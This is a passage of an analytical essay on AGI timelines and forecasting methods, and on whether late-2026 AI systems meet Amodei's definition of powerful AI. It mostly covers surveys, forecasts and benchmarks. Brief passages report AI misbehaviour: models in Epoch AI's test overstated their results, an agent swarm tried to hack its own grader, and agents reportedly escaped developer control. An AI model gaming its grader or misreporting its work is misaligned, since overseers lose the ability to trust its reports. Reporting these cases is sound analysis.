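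Forecasts also depend on how the question is asked, even when the definition stays the same. Half the researchers named the years by which they thought a milestone would have a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of being feasible, and the other half gave probabilities for fixed dates. The first group put the 50 percent date for HLMI 17 years away, and the second put it 34 years away. The published date of 2047 combines these two results, about 2040 and 2057. Grace and colleagues don't know which way of asking is more accurate.

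The dates for single tasks don't fit the date for HLMI either. Researchers expected AI to take 27 years, until about 2050, to solve a long-standing mathematics problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. That is three years later than the date for machines that do every task better than people, including mathematics. A different selection of people answered each question, but groups this large should not differ so much by chance.

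Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a Millennium Prize problem, even later than an older survey's median. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of these problems in September 2026.

Between 2022 and 2023, the 50 percent date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier and the one for full automation moved 48 years earlier. A rough calculation suggests that opinion changed by about the same amount on both. In the 2023 survey, the average probability of HLMI rose from 10 percent in 2027 to 50 percent in 2047, or two points a year. The probability of full automation rose from 10 percent in 2037 to 50 percent in 2116, or about half a point a year. At those rates, each shift equals a change of about 25 percentage points. Because the probability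 of full automation rises so slowly, even a modest change of opinion moves its 50 percent date by decades.

A forecast for a hard milestone can still set a minimum probability for an easier one. Machines that did every task better than people would also outdo Nobel Prize winners in most fields, so anyone who gives HLMI a 10 percent chance by 2027 should give AI that outdoes Nobel Prize winners in most fields at least the same chance. That minimum is higher than the 6 percent Greenblatt gave powerful AI for early 2027, even though he expected powerful AI much sooner than most of these researchers expected HLMI. An average of thousands of opinions gives early dates a higher probability because it includes some people who expect HLMI almost immediately.

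### One set of beliefs, four dates

Suppose a forecaster divides all paid work into ten kinds, each with the same total wages. For each kind, she writes down the year she expects AI to do it better and more cheaply than the best people.

| Kind of work | Year |
|---|---|
| Programming | 2027 |
| Mathematics | 2027 |
| Accounting and administration | 2028 |
| Biology and other sciences | 2029 |
| Engineering design | 2029 |
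| Writing and media | 2030 |
| Law and management | 2032 |
| Driving and delivery | 2035 |
| Building and repair | 2042 |
| Nursing and care | 2055 |

She also expects that by 2029 AI will work for weeks without supervision and there will be enough chips to run millions of copies. She thinks society will need about 15 years to reorganise once AI can do most paid work. When a journalist asks her when "advanced AI" will arrive, she asks which kind the journalist means.

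| Definition | What has to happen | Her date |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI, on the looser reading | AI leads in three of Amodei's five fields | 2029 |
| AGI in OpenAI's charter | AI leads in six of the ten kinds of work | 2030 |
| Transformative AI | Society has reorganised around AI | 2045 |
| HLMI | AI leads in all ten kinds of work | 2055 |

Her dates are 26 years apart, although she has not disagreed with anyone. Her forecast barely changes if she switches between powerful AI and the charter's AGI, but it changes a great deal if she switches from either of them to HLMI.

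Different news would also change each date. If she sees a better robot and concludes that AI will manage nursing by 2045, her date for HLMI moves ten years earlier and her date for powerful AI stays where it is. If AI solves a famous mathematical problem tomorrow, her date for HLMI should not change, because it depends on when she expects AI to manage nursing.

When the dates are uncertain, a definition that includes the word "every" also makes the forecast later. Suppose she gives AI a 50 percent chance of mastering nursing by 2055 and an 80 percent chance of mastering building work by then, and thinks the two are independent. The chance that it masters both is 0.5 × 0.8, or 40 percent. So her 50 percent date for HLMI has to be later than 2055, and each additional kind of work that could cause a delay makes it later still. A definition that requires only "most" kinds of work avoids this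 problem, because AI can meet it without mastering the few kinds that take longest.

### Forecasting platforms and expert panels

Metaculus is an online platform that combines its members' forecasts of future events. A survey can leave each respondent to interpret "every task", but a Metaculus question needs written conditions for deciding whether the event has happened. The site has questions about "weak" and "strong" AGI with different sets of conditions, some of which include robotics.

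A system could meet every condition on a list like Metaculus's without being able to hold a job for a week. Another system could be a better scientist than any human and still fail to meet them all because it can't control a robot well enough. Sarma and colleagues point out that writing checkable conditions narrows the target, which probably makes the dates forecast on Metaculus earlier than those from surveys with broader definitions.

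They report that in early 2026 the site's forecast date for AGI was about 2033. Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, gives the same date for the forecast in June 2025, from a question about when someone will devise, test and publicly announce the first general AI system. For the forecast in 2020, however, one gives about 2070 and the other 2043. They may have used different questions or different months. Both show that members now expect AGI sooner, but anyone who cites the size of the change should check what the earlier date referred to.

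The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which began publishing results in November 2025. The median expert expected AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040. This forecast is about AI's effect, so an expert could agree with it whether powerful AI arrives in 2027 or 2035.

The panel also forecast narrower events. Sarma and colleagues report that a quarter of its experts gave AI an 81 percent chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30 percent. This disagreement has little to do with definitions, since the list of problems is public.

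The Brier score, a standard way to score a forecast, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. If the panel's question resolves in AI's favour, a forecast of 81 percent will score about 0.04 and one of 30 percent will score 0.49. Todd, who is also on the panel, gave a 7 percent chance of a solution by December 2027, which would score 0.86.

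### The AI Futures Project's milestones

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, forecasts several milestones separately. It defines two of them by whether a company would rather keep its human workers or its AI systems.

| Milestone | Definition |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | The leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI |
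| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks |

In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's 50 percent date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, that date had moved to November 2027. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) focused on the two harder milestones in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development by much. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI will arrive before 2028.

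In August, Lifland gave a 50 percent chance that an Automated Coder, which only has to replace programmers, would arrive by January 2030. Three months later, he expected AI that could replace the researchers as well to arrive by the end of 2027.

The main reason was METR's assessment of Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI's help caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI's help alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speedup that large from AI by November.

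They estimated the date in several ways. Simple extrapolations put a Superhuman AI Researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. They also reran their model and kept only the simulated futures that matched the 1.7 figure, which gave a median of February 2027. That date deserves less trust than the others because the model had given the acceleration a very low probability, and the group has not worked out why it was wrong. The simulated futures that match may therefore differ from the real one in other ways. Adding an estimate of AI's contribution in May made the date later. AI Futures Project had already acknowledged in *AI Futures Model* (2025) that its overall forecasts rest partly on intuition.

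The November update also describes Top-Expert-Dominating AI in one place as AI that can automate all white-collar work and in another as AI that is better than top experts at virtually all tasks. A system could do every office job adequately and cheaply without outperforming top experts at any of them, so the two descriptions might have different probabilities.

None of these milestones exactly matches powerful AI. A Superhuman AI Researcher comes close to Greenblatt's main test, which is whether AI can take over AI research. Top-Expert-Dominating AI is closer to the strict reading of Amodei's definition, in which the model outperforms the most capable humans at every remote task. The same forecasters therefore consider powerful AI by the end of 2027 likely under Greenblatt's test and about 50% likely under the strict reading.

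### Disagreement that remains with a fixed definition

Sarma and colleagues conclude that definitions explain much of the disagreement about dates, but not all. People with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data still reach very different conclusions. In Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), for example, three colleagues at the AI Futures Project used the same model to date the same milestone, the Automated Coder, and disagreed.

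| Forecaster | 10 percent chance by | 50 percent chance by | 90 percent chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Their 50 percent dates are just over two years apart, far less than the 69 years between HLMI and full automation, but their 90 percent dates are 40 years apart. They roughly agreed about what would happen if the trend continued, and disagreed much more about how likely it was to continue.

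Some of the disagreement comes from measurements. The three also published a simple model of coding "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up an AI company's programmers. The model assumes that the uplift minus one doubles every d months. If the uplift is now u and an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20, the Automated Coder will arrive in d × log₂(19/(u − 1)) months.

Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 and a doubling time of five months, which puts the date 21 months away, in May 2028. In April, Anthropic's employees reported an average uplift of 4, which would bring the date forward to about September 2027. A METR study found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thinks this is too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.04 would put the date in spring 2030. Different estimates of current uplift can therefore move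 the forecast by two and a half years.

Other disagreements are about questions that no current measurement can settle. Sarma and colleagues identify three such questions as "cruxes", meaning that their answers would change a person's forecast.

The main disagreement about capability is whether larger versions of current systems, with only small improvements in design, will be enough to reach powerful AI. People who think they will point out that scaling laws have held over an enormous range and that many different abilities have appeared as models have grown. Turing Award winner Yann LeCun thinks language models can't reach human-level intelligence because they lack a model of the world and can't plan. Developers may also run out of good human-written text between 2026 and 2032, which could limit further scaling.

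Some sceptics go further and doubt that current systems could invent the design that would replace them. If these sceptics are right, a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 is very unlikely, however much AI speeds up Anthropic's programmers today. Sarma and colleagues suggest watching whether models from training runs that cost $10 billion or more can handle truly unfamiliar tasks. But researchers don't yet have a reliable way to tell whether a model is doing that or skilfully recombining what it has already seen.

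The diffusion crux is how fast such abilities would change the economy. It doesn't affect the date of powerful AI, but it determines how much later transformative AI comes (15 years later for the imaginary forecaster). Sarma and colleagues expect this crux to be the hardest to resolve gradually, because both sides can explain the same evidence. For example, a study of Danish workers found almost no effect on the labour market as a whole by early 2024, which fits both slow diffusion and the early part of a productivity J-curve.

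Forecasters disagree about takeoff, meaning how quickly AI would improve after reaching human level. On the gradual view, AI speeds up research slightly, then modestly, then dramatically, and people have years to see what is happening. On the rapid view, AI that automates AI research could compress years of progress into weeks or months, possibly before anyone outside the company developing it notices. On a third view, shortages of hardware, data or new ideas could delay superintelligence until a decade or more after AI fully automates research. Someone who holds the third view could accept the AI Futures Project's date for a Superhuman AI Researcher and still not expect superintelligence until the late 2030s.

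"Takeoff" also has competing definitions. Bostrom measures the time from human-level AI to superintelligence and calls takeoff fast if it takes minutes to days. AI researcher Paul Christiano measures economic growth and calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year. That means annual growth of about 19 percent before growth of 100 percent. If a company's human-level AI became superintelligent in a day but the company kept it locked away for a decade, the takeoff would be fast by Bostrom's definition, though the economic changes Christiano measures would not yet have begun.

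The main positions in the debate combine different answers to these questions. Sarma and colleagues call Amodei a "scaling maximalist", someone who thinks current methods are enough and expects AGI between the late 2020s and early 2030s. People who think AI needs new ideas give dates from the 2030s to the 2050s or later, depending on how new the ideas have to be. "Economic skeptics" may accept Amodei's date for the technology but still expect the economy to change only in the 2040s or later.

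### Weaknesses of the forecasting methods

Sarma and colleagues say the most basic weakness is that so few forecasts have resolved. A weather forecaster can check after a few months whether it rained on about 70 percent of the days given a 70 percent chance of rain. Nobody can check forecasts of AGI this way, because AGI will arrive at most once. Metaculus has a good record on short-term questions, but skill at those may not carry over to an unprecedented event many years away.

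Working from limited data, researchers have found a pattern in old predictions in which AGI is always 15 to 25 years away. The 2023 survey's forecast of HLMI in 24 years fits this pattern, but the 2016 and 2022 surveys' forecasts of 45 and 38 years don't.

In 2020 Cotra estimated when developers would have enough compute to match the human brain, adjusting for how efficiently they use it, and arrived at a median of about 2050. Later analyses with newer data moved this to around 2030. Estimates of the brain's computing power differ by factors of ten or more, and modest changes in the assumptions can shift the result by decades. Nobody has shown that matching the brain's compute would produce AGI. Sarma and colleagues want independent researchers to test compute-based models as thoroughly as climate models are tested, which nobody has yet done.

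They also treat agreement between methods as evidence, because surveys, forecasting platforms and compute models have all moved towards earlier dates. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the people who answer surveys, forecast on Metaculus and build models read about the same new systems at the same time and could all overreact.

Forecasters depend on AI companies for much of their evidence. Only the companies have complete records of how much research their AI does, and what they publish relies heavily on reports from their own employees. METR is independent of Anthropic, but its assessment covered only one company, and the AI Futures Project moved its dates largely because of that assessment. Some people treat the companies' huge investments as a sign that AGI is near. Sarma and colleagues point out that this reasoning can be circular, since the firms that invest the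 most often make the boldest forecasts. They add that a firm may spend heavily just because it fears falling behind. They recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the companies they make predictions about, and that the companies keep internal records, in standard formats, of how much of their research AI does, which they could share if coordination became necessary.

Independent forecasters have not always been accurate, though. Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that the general public and superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting geopolitical events, had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Most forecasters expected the best models to reach an 80 percent time horizon of three hours by the end of 2026, and the models reached it in April. Leaders of AI companies were only a little too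 optimistic. Anyone who had assumed that what these leaders predicted within six months would take six to 18 months would have done well.

This record covers only a short period, and its questions are closely related. One unexpected improvement in training can raise scores in mathematics, programming and long tasks together, so several wrong forecasts may come from a single mistake. Most forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. The results are good evidence that people underestimated how fast AI would improve on measurable tasks, but we can't tell from them who is right about HLMI, because its arrival depends more on the last task AI masters than on the average one.

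## How the systems of late 2026 compare with the definition

By December 2026 AI had proved some of the most famous conjectures in mathematics, but no publicly known system had all six of Amodei's properties. The best evidence of AI's abilities comes from fields where a computer can check the answer. There is much less evidence in biology, and models are still poor at writing fiction and organising events.

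Some of the most impressive results come from models that their developers have not released. The public cannot test these models on other tasks, and knows them mainly through the successes their developers choose to publish. The results also come from several different models, so they do not show that a single system could achieve them all.

| Property | Verdict | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields | Partly met | Met in mathematics and close in programming; not shown in biology or engineering; not met in writing |
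| Every interface, with more skill than the most capable humans | Partly met | Models have the interfaces but often lack the skill |
| Autonomous work for hours, days or weeks | Partly met | Models manage about a week of software work half the time, and much less on some other tasks |
| Control of physical tools | Met at a low level | The definition sets no level of skill |
| Millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed | Not shown | The number of copies is plausible, but whole tasks can take as long as they take people |
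| Copies that work alone or together | Partly met | Copies clearly work well alone; there is less evidence about teamwork |

### Mathematics and computer science

The Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved it and a more general version of it.

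Alpöge chose the approach. In one of OpenAI's October results, he recognised a simple form of an argument by Stepanov. Stepanov's argument settles a version of the problem in which polynomials replace whole numbers. It depends on multiplicity, as when a polynomial has the same root several times, and whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. Alpöge and Claude imitated multiplicity with a chain of "theta lifts", an operation from another part of number theory, and Claude suggested how long the chain should be. Alpöge writes that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", and that he has not yet mastered much of the mathematics in the proof.

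He published the proof only in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. It has 175,187 files and about 17 million lines. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes an independent check at the University of Waterloo. All the files compiled, the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, and a second, independently written checking program found no errors. So the proof is correct, but people are still working out how to explain it. Rubinstein's draft guide is 265 pages long and relies on thirteen statements it does not prove.

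OpenAI's October release is better evidence of what a model can do without an expert to guide it. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company gave its model about 4,000 problems and published 722 papers, sorted into 372 groups. Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. If each group is one problem, the model solved or made progress on about 9 percent of the 4,000 problems. These were open research problems, and no mathematician has produced hundreds of such results across so many fields at once. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes the results to an internal model that the public could not use.

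One of the papers proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, improving even slightly on the approximate answer a standard method gives is as hard as some of the hardest problems in computing. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years. She found a "completely new bizarre code" at the centre of the proof, unlike those that researchers had been using. This matters for Amodei's definition because such a construction is hard to explain as a recombination of familiar methods.

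Anthropic and OpenAI published separate proofs of the conjecture VP ≠ VNP on the same day in November. The conjecture concerns two ways of turning a square table of numbers into a single number. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Computers can calculate the determinant of a large table efficiently, but the new proofs establish that no comparably short sequence of additions and multiplications gives the permanent. Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that researchers had regarded this since the late 1970s as a warm-up for P ≠ NP, the central open question of computer science. The two proofs appear to use similar techniques, and more than one company can now produce results at this level.

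Released models can also do original mathematics. In the same post, Aaronson describes a new algorithm for finding minimum spanning trees, the sets of links with the lowest total weight that connect every point in a network. Researchers had sought for decades an algorithm that makes no random choices and whose running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network. The three computer scientists who published the new algorithm wrote that GPT-6.2 Astra, a publicly available model, had generated the main ideas with "minimal human intellectual intervention". They then checked, simplified and clarified the work.

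The objection that AI companies pick problems that happen to suit AI doesn't work against the Riemann hypothesis proof or OpenAI's release. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Yudkowsky's reply that this was a reasonable suspicion until the Riemann hypothesis, which people had named in advance as a warning sign more often than any other problem. A week before the announcement, forecasters on Metaculus still expected a solution in about 2035. OpenAI gave its model 4,000 problems, too many to have been chosen very carefully.

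AI therefore meets Amodei's standard in mathematics and comes close in programming. The Riemann proof, written largely by AI, is a very large program that compiles. But programming also includes deciding what a vague request means and keeping a product working for years. Naam's comparison of benchmarks with work inside AI companies also suggests that models are much less reliable at ordinary engineering tasks than their test scores imply.

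Models have also made discoveries in cryptography, which draws on both mathematics and programming. In July, Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that Claude Mythos Preview and one researcher had found an attack that effectively halved the key strength of HAWK, a proposed digital signature system. Experts had been reviewing HAWK for two years. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, though they saw no immediate threat to the public. The companies are keeping the methods secret, so outside researchers cannot yet compare these discoveries with the work of the best human cryptographers.

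### Biology, engineering and writing

Biology is the first field in Amodei's list and the one he knows best. In June he wrote that AI had made gains there similar to its gains in programming, but he gave no example of a discovery. The medical benefits he listed, including more drug candidates and drugs with larger effects, were all predictions. He added that nobody knew exactly how AI would speed up such work.

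The lack of famous results doesn't prove that models are bad at biology. If a model had a brilliant idea for a cancer drug today, people would need years to find out whether the drug worked, while Lean can check a proof in days. If a model spotted an overlooked use for existing knowledge, as people eventually did with CRISPR, someone would still have to test it in an experiment. Engineering outside software has the same problem, because a simulation of a new turbine may rest on wrong assumptions, and someone has to build the turbine to find out.

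Current models do not appear to meet the definition's standard for fiction. In January a writer at Planned Obsolescence (2026), a blog about AI, made ten predictions about what AI would be able to do by the end of the year, and scored them in August with the help of two AI models. By then, AI could probably turn a one-paragraph prompt into a two-hour visual novel, an illustrated game in which the player makes choices, as good as the worst ones on sale. It clearly could not yet produce a ten-hour text adventure as good as *Counterfeit Monkey*, a game the blogger admires. Amodei's definition requires "extremely good novels", a much higher standard than either.

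Models also explain their own discoveries badly. Moshkovitz called the Unique Games paper "so horribly written" that nobody could read it without help from AI, and complained about irrelevant citations and results used without explanation. OpenAI has promised to improve the exposition in future releases. Alpöge had Claude write up the Riemann proof in ordinary mathematical language, but the result spelled out even obvious steps. Its first theorem began by stating that a number other than one half must be greater or less than one half. The write-up was over 250,000 pages long, and he decided not to publish it.

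These examples suggest that models often lack a sense of what the reader already knows and will find interesting. Fiction requires that sense too, so the poor papers are some evidence that models write poor fiction, though not proof, since a good mathematician can be a bad novelist.

Amodei's definition requires models to surpass the best people in most fields, but they clearly do so in only one of his five. They come close in another and fall short in a third, and there is too little evidence to judge biology and engineering.

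### Judgement in research

A scientist also has to decide which problems are worth working on, which experiments to run and what the results mean. Researchers call this "taste". It matters to the definition because powerful AI has to direct experiments more skillfully than the most capable humans.

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured part of it with eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model being tested designed each experiment and interpreted the outcome, while the same separate AI agent always did the programming, so a model couldn't get a high score just by being a good programmer. Each attempt was limited to 40 hours on an advanced chip or 120 hours of elapsed time, whichever ran out first. Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, with at least two on each problem, and compared the models with the best human attempt.

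Claude Opus 5.5, a released model, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts. If the best expert needed 23 hours of computing to reach a certain score, the model would typically need ten. The 95 percent confidence interval for the efficiency ratio runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the true advantage could be small. The model cost about one thirtieth as much per attempt.

The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of their final results has continued to double about every 14.6 months. The newest models therefore reach a good answer much sooner than their predecessors, but their final answers have not improved as much. The human standard is also lower than "the best of 24 experts" might suggest, because if each expert attempted one problem, the model was compared with the best of about three people.

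TasteVal gives every model a problem that someone else has chosen, while *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can recognise a good one. Experienced AI safety researchers rated research proposals that a model had written, then discussed their disagreements and revised their ratings. The test uses 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers felt strongly that one was better. Fable 5, an Anthropic model, chose the same proposal as the researchers 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for another human researcher and 50 percent for guessing. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error on the model's score is about ten points, so the model may have done hardly better than chance.

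Models are also poor at predicting where a field will go. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu, Ning and colleagues (2026) gave six models the literature up to 2025 in four research areas, had them write more than 90,000 proposals, and compared these with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the researchers in broad direction but fell far behind on concrete approaches. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because a model would lose points for having a better idea than anyone in the field.

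Two other studies tested whether AI could do the research itself. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published in October, Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both wrote reports that overstated their results. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, even though they already had information about the human method. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions with unpublished answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results.

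Opus 5.5 is newer than the models that Epoch AI first tested, which may explain part of the difference from TasteVal. The tasks also differ. A researcher can improve a score quickly by trying sensible experiments in a sensible order, but inventing a method may require an idea unlike anything tried before. AI has had such ideas in mathematics, where it can test many of them at little cost and discard the failures. In AI research each test uses expensive computing, and in biology each test may take weeks.

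### Remote work

Models released in 2026 can read text, look at images, use a browser and control a mouse and keyboard. The definition's requirement of skill is harder to meet. In February, Amodei said the best score on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary desktop tasks, was only 65 to 70 percent.

The predictions on the blog Planned Obsolescence are useful here because they concern whole tasks that most people understand. The blogger gave an 80 percent chance that in 2026 AI would be able to organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests, including the date, invitations, food and a themed cake. By August each part seemed easy enough for a model, but there was no clear example of one organising the whole party. An AI might have managed it if someone had spent more time and money on the setup than a birthday party would justify.

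The blogger wrote that AI was "very clearly far from" being able to plan a wedding for 100 guests, and blamed a lack of reliability and judgement. The AI would have to find a venue within the budget, negotiate with caterers and photographers, and update the seating plan as guests replied. None of this requires genius, but if the AI forgets a guest's allergy or books the photographer for the wrong day, it can't simply try again, as it can with a failed proof.

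Amodei's definition also mentions making videos. In August, AI products could produce short scenes, but the blogger could not find a case of AI turning a one-paragraph prompt into a coherent four-minute film with two characters and a plot. That seemed likely to change before the end of the year.

Games test how well a model copes with an unfamiliar interface. Claude Opus 4.7 finished *Pokémon Red* in May after about 112,000 steps and several months of play, and Fable finished *Pokémon FireRed* in June in about 50 hours. That is good progress, since the blogger predicted only that AI would play as well as a typical ten-year-old. In *Slay the Spire*, a card game that rewards planning, agents with software designed for the game won six of ten attempts at the easiest level and none of 21 at a slightly harder one. A top human player with 50 hours of practice would do far better.

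These assessments are four months old, and companies have since released stronger models. But models would have to improve enormously to meet the definition, because it compares them with the world's best wedding planner and best film-maker.

### Long tasks and physical tools

For software, METR's latest 50 percent time horizon of about a working week is within Amodei's range of "hours, days, or weeks".

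Performance on other work may be much worse. At the ratio METR found in January, a 40-hour horizon for software would correspond to 24 minutes to an hour for tasks that involve operating a computer by looking at its screen. The ratio may well have changed since, but it would have to fall a lot before a model could handle a week of general office work.

Amodei's wording could also refer to how long the AI itself works, and by that measure models do better. In TasteVal they had up to five days to design one experiment after another without a human researcher. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported in December that two of OpenAI's released models had broken into its hardest simulated company network without help, every time they completed the test. Breaking in takes a long series of steps, each depending on the ones before. But the network had no active defenders,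 and the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, so the result doesn't show how they would perform against a real company.

Both of these tasks have a clear goal, as does proving a theorem. A "smart employee" also has to notice when the goal is unclear and ask about it, which none of these tests measures. The reports that overstated results in Epoch AI's test point to a related weakness, because a failure reported as a success is harder for an employer to deal with than one reported accurately.

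Physical control is the easiest property to satisfy, because even clumsy control is enough. A model that can write software can send instructions to any computer-controlled laboratory instrument. It would be much stronger evidence if a model directed many rounds of a laboratory's experiments and the laboratory then made an important discovery. That would also help to settle whether models meet Amodei's standard in biology.

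### Copies, speed and teamwork

AI companies do not publish how many copies of a model they can run, but a rough calculation suggests that millions are plausible. A company that trained a model on 100,000 chips would have to run 20 copies per chip to reach two million. With 500,000 chips, it would need only four per chip. Companies already serve many users at once on the same chips. But a copy that works all day, keeps a long record of its work and reasons at length uses far more memory and computing than answering a user's occasional questions does.

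Models have met the speed part of the definition since 2024 if human speed refers only to reading and writing. Their speed on whole tasks varies. Alpöge's timeline for the Riemann proof starts on 6 October and, as Mowshowitz notes, ends on 16 November. He and Claude therefore took six weeks to solve a problem that mathematicians had been unable to solve for over 150 years. But Fable took 50 hours on *Pokémon FireRed*, about as long as a ten-year-old would need.

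The blog Planned Obsolescence argues that Fable still learned the game more efficiently than a child because it used much less computation. The blog estimates that one second of activity in a child's brain takes as much computation as a frontier model uses to process 2,500 tokens. This efficiency is relevant to Chollet's idea of intelligence, but Amodei's definition concerns speed, and Fable was no faster than a child.

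The October mathematics results are good evidence that copies can work independently, since most came from single agents working on separate problems. The Riemann proof is more informative about teamwork. If Claude wrote all 17.4 million lines of Lean during Alpöge's six-week timeline, it averaged about five lines a second, not counting any reasoning or failed attempts. That rate almost certainly required many copies working at the same time, and their 175,187 files fitted together without an error.

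However, their proof was far longer than necessary. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines, about 1/230 of its original length. Some of the saving may have come from a simpler argument, but a human team that wrote so much extra would seem badly organised.

Agents can also cooperate towards the wrong goal. Amodei writes that in the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, the swarm of agents also tried to hack into the program grading its performance. He adds that similar but less serious incidents have happened at other companies, including Anthropic.

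### The case that powerful AI has arrived

Amodei's three examples of superior intelligence were proving unsolved theorems, writing difficult codebases from scratch and writing extremely good novels. AI has proved unsolved theorems far better than anyone expected and is close to writing difficult codebases from scratch, so only the example of novels remains. Someone who read his essay in October 2024 and then learned that AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis would probably have concluded that powerful AI existed.

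People who now cite weddings and novels as things AI can't handle may be changing their standard after AI met the earlier one. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have agreed that it would be alarming if AI agents escaped from their developers' control and conspired to hack websites, or if AI solved the Millennium Prize problems. Both have now happened. He objects to people who respond to each new achievement by saying that they never doubted it and naming something else that AI can't do.

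Nobel Prize winners also have weaknesses. A great physicist can be a genius even if she can't organise a wedding or write a novel. The looser reading of the definition allows for this, since it only requires AI to lead in "most relevant fields". If these are the fields that matter for increasing knowledge faster, one could argue that mathematics, theoretical computer science, cryptography and programming are already enough.

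Most of the evidence of weakness comes from released models, some of them several months old. OpenAI got its best mathematical results from a model that the public couldn't use, and that model may also be better than released ones at biology or at judging research. Anthropic's 2025 version of the definition is also easier to meet, because it leaves out the requirements for writing, copies and teamwork.

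### The case that it has not

Aaronson is right that sceptics keep changing their standards, but Amodei's definition has hardly changed since 2024. It already included biology, writing novels, making videos, directing experiments and giving directions to people, so applying those requirements now doesn't add new ones. Solving a Millennium Prize problem was a reasonable alarm signal, but Amodei didn't use it as his definition.

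Most of AI's best results are also on problems whose answers can be checked. A proof, a working program and an attack on a cryptographic system all either succeed or fail, so a model can make thousands of attempts and keep the one that works. A model that is good at such problems can do well in mathematics, theoretical computer science, cryptography and programming without being better than a good graduate student at biology. Kapoor and colleagues wrote in November of a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones. Amodei told Patel that hard-to-check work was his one fundamental uncertainty.

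An unreleased model may already do such work brilliantly, but there is little evidence of it. Companies have a strong commercial interest in announcing a major medical discovery, and they have been quick to announce their discoveries in mathematics. A company might have good reasons to keep a dangerous ability secret, but when Anthropic and OpenAI withheld their cryptographic methods, they still announced that the ability existed.

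The disagreement depends on how one reads a few phrases in the definition.

| Words in the definition | Reading that favours arrival | Reading that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| "smarter" | Solves problems that defeated the best people | Also chooses good problems and explains the answers |
| "most relevant fields" | Fields in which a computer can check the result | At least three of the five that Amodei names |
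| "all of these tasks" | Difficult intellectual tasks | Everything a person can do remotely, including planning a wedding |
| "hours, days, or weeks" | About a week of software work, half the time | A week of any office work, with the reliability of a good employee |
| "millions of instances" | The chips could probably run them | Someone has shown that they can, at full speed |

The case against powerful AI having arrived is stronger, because the case for it needs the more generous reading in nearly every row. It is hard to read "most relevant fields" that generously when biology is the first field listed. A model that proved as good at biology and engineering as it is at mathematics might meet Anthropic's easier version of the definition quite soon, but every known system is still far from meeting a strict reading of the original.

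### What Anthropic and its critics say

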